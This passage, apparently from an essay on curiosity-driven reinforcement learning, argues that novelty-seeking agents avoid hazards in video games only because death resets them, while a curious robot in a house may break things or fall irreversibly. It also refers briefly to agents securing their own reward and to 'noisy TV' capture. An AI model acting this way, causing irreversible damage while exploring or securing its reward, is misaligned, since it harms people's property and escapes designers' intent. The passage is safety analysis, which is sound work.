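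Curiosity encourages caution only where accidents have predictable results and the agent gets another try. Video games meet both conditions, which makes this problem easy to miss. Curious agents avoided dying in them only because death returned them to a familiar starting point, where there was little new to see. A robot that falls down a stairwell doesn't return to the start, and one that breaks a vase gets to see something new.

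This argument rests on much weaker assumptions than the one about securing reward. They are only that the environment contains irreversible harms, that the agent can't recognise them in advance, and that it keeps trying new things. The agent doesn't need to understand its reward or plan to protect it, so the danger could arise with fairly simple systems, such as a curious robot in a house.

Capture can also keep an agent away from hazards. An agent that gets close to the maximum possible reward from watching a television has little reason to try the lever. Fixes that remove the reward for noise make the agent explore again, as intended, but it may then encounter those hazards. Outside a simulator, a designer who fixes capture therefore has to limit where the agent can go and what it can break, because the curiosity reward won't set those limits.
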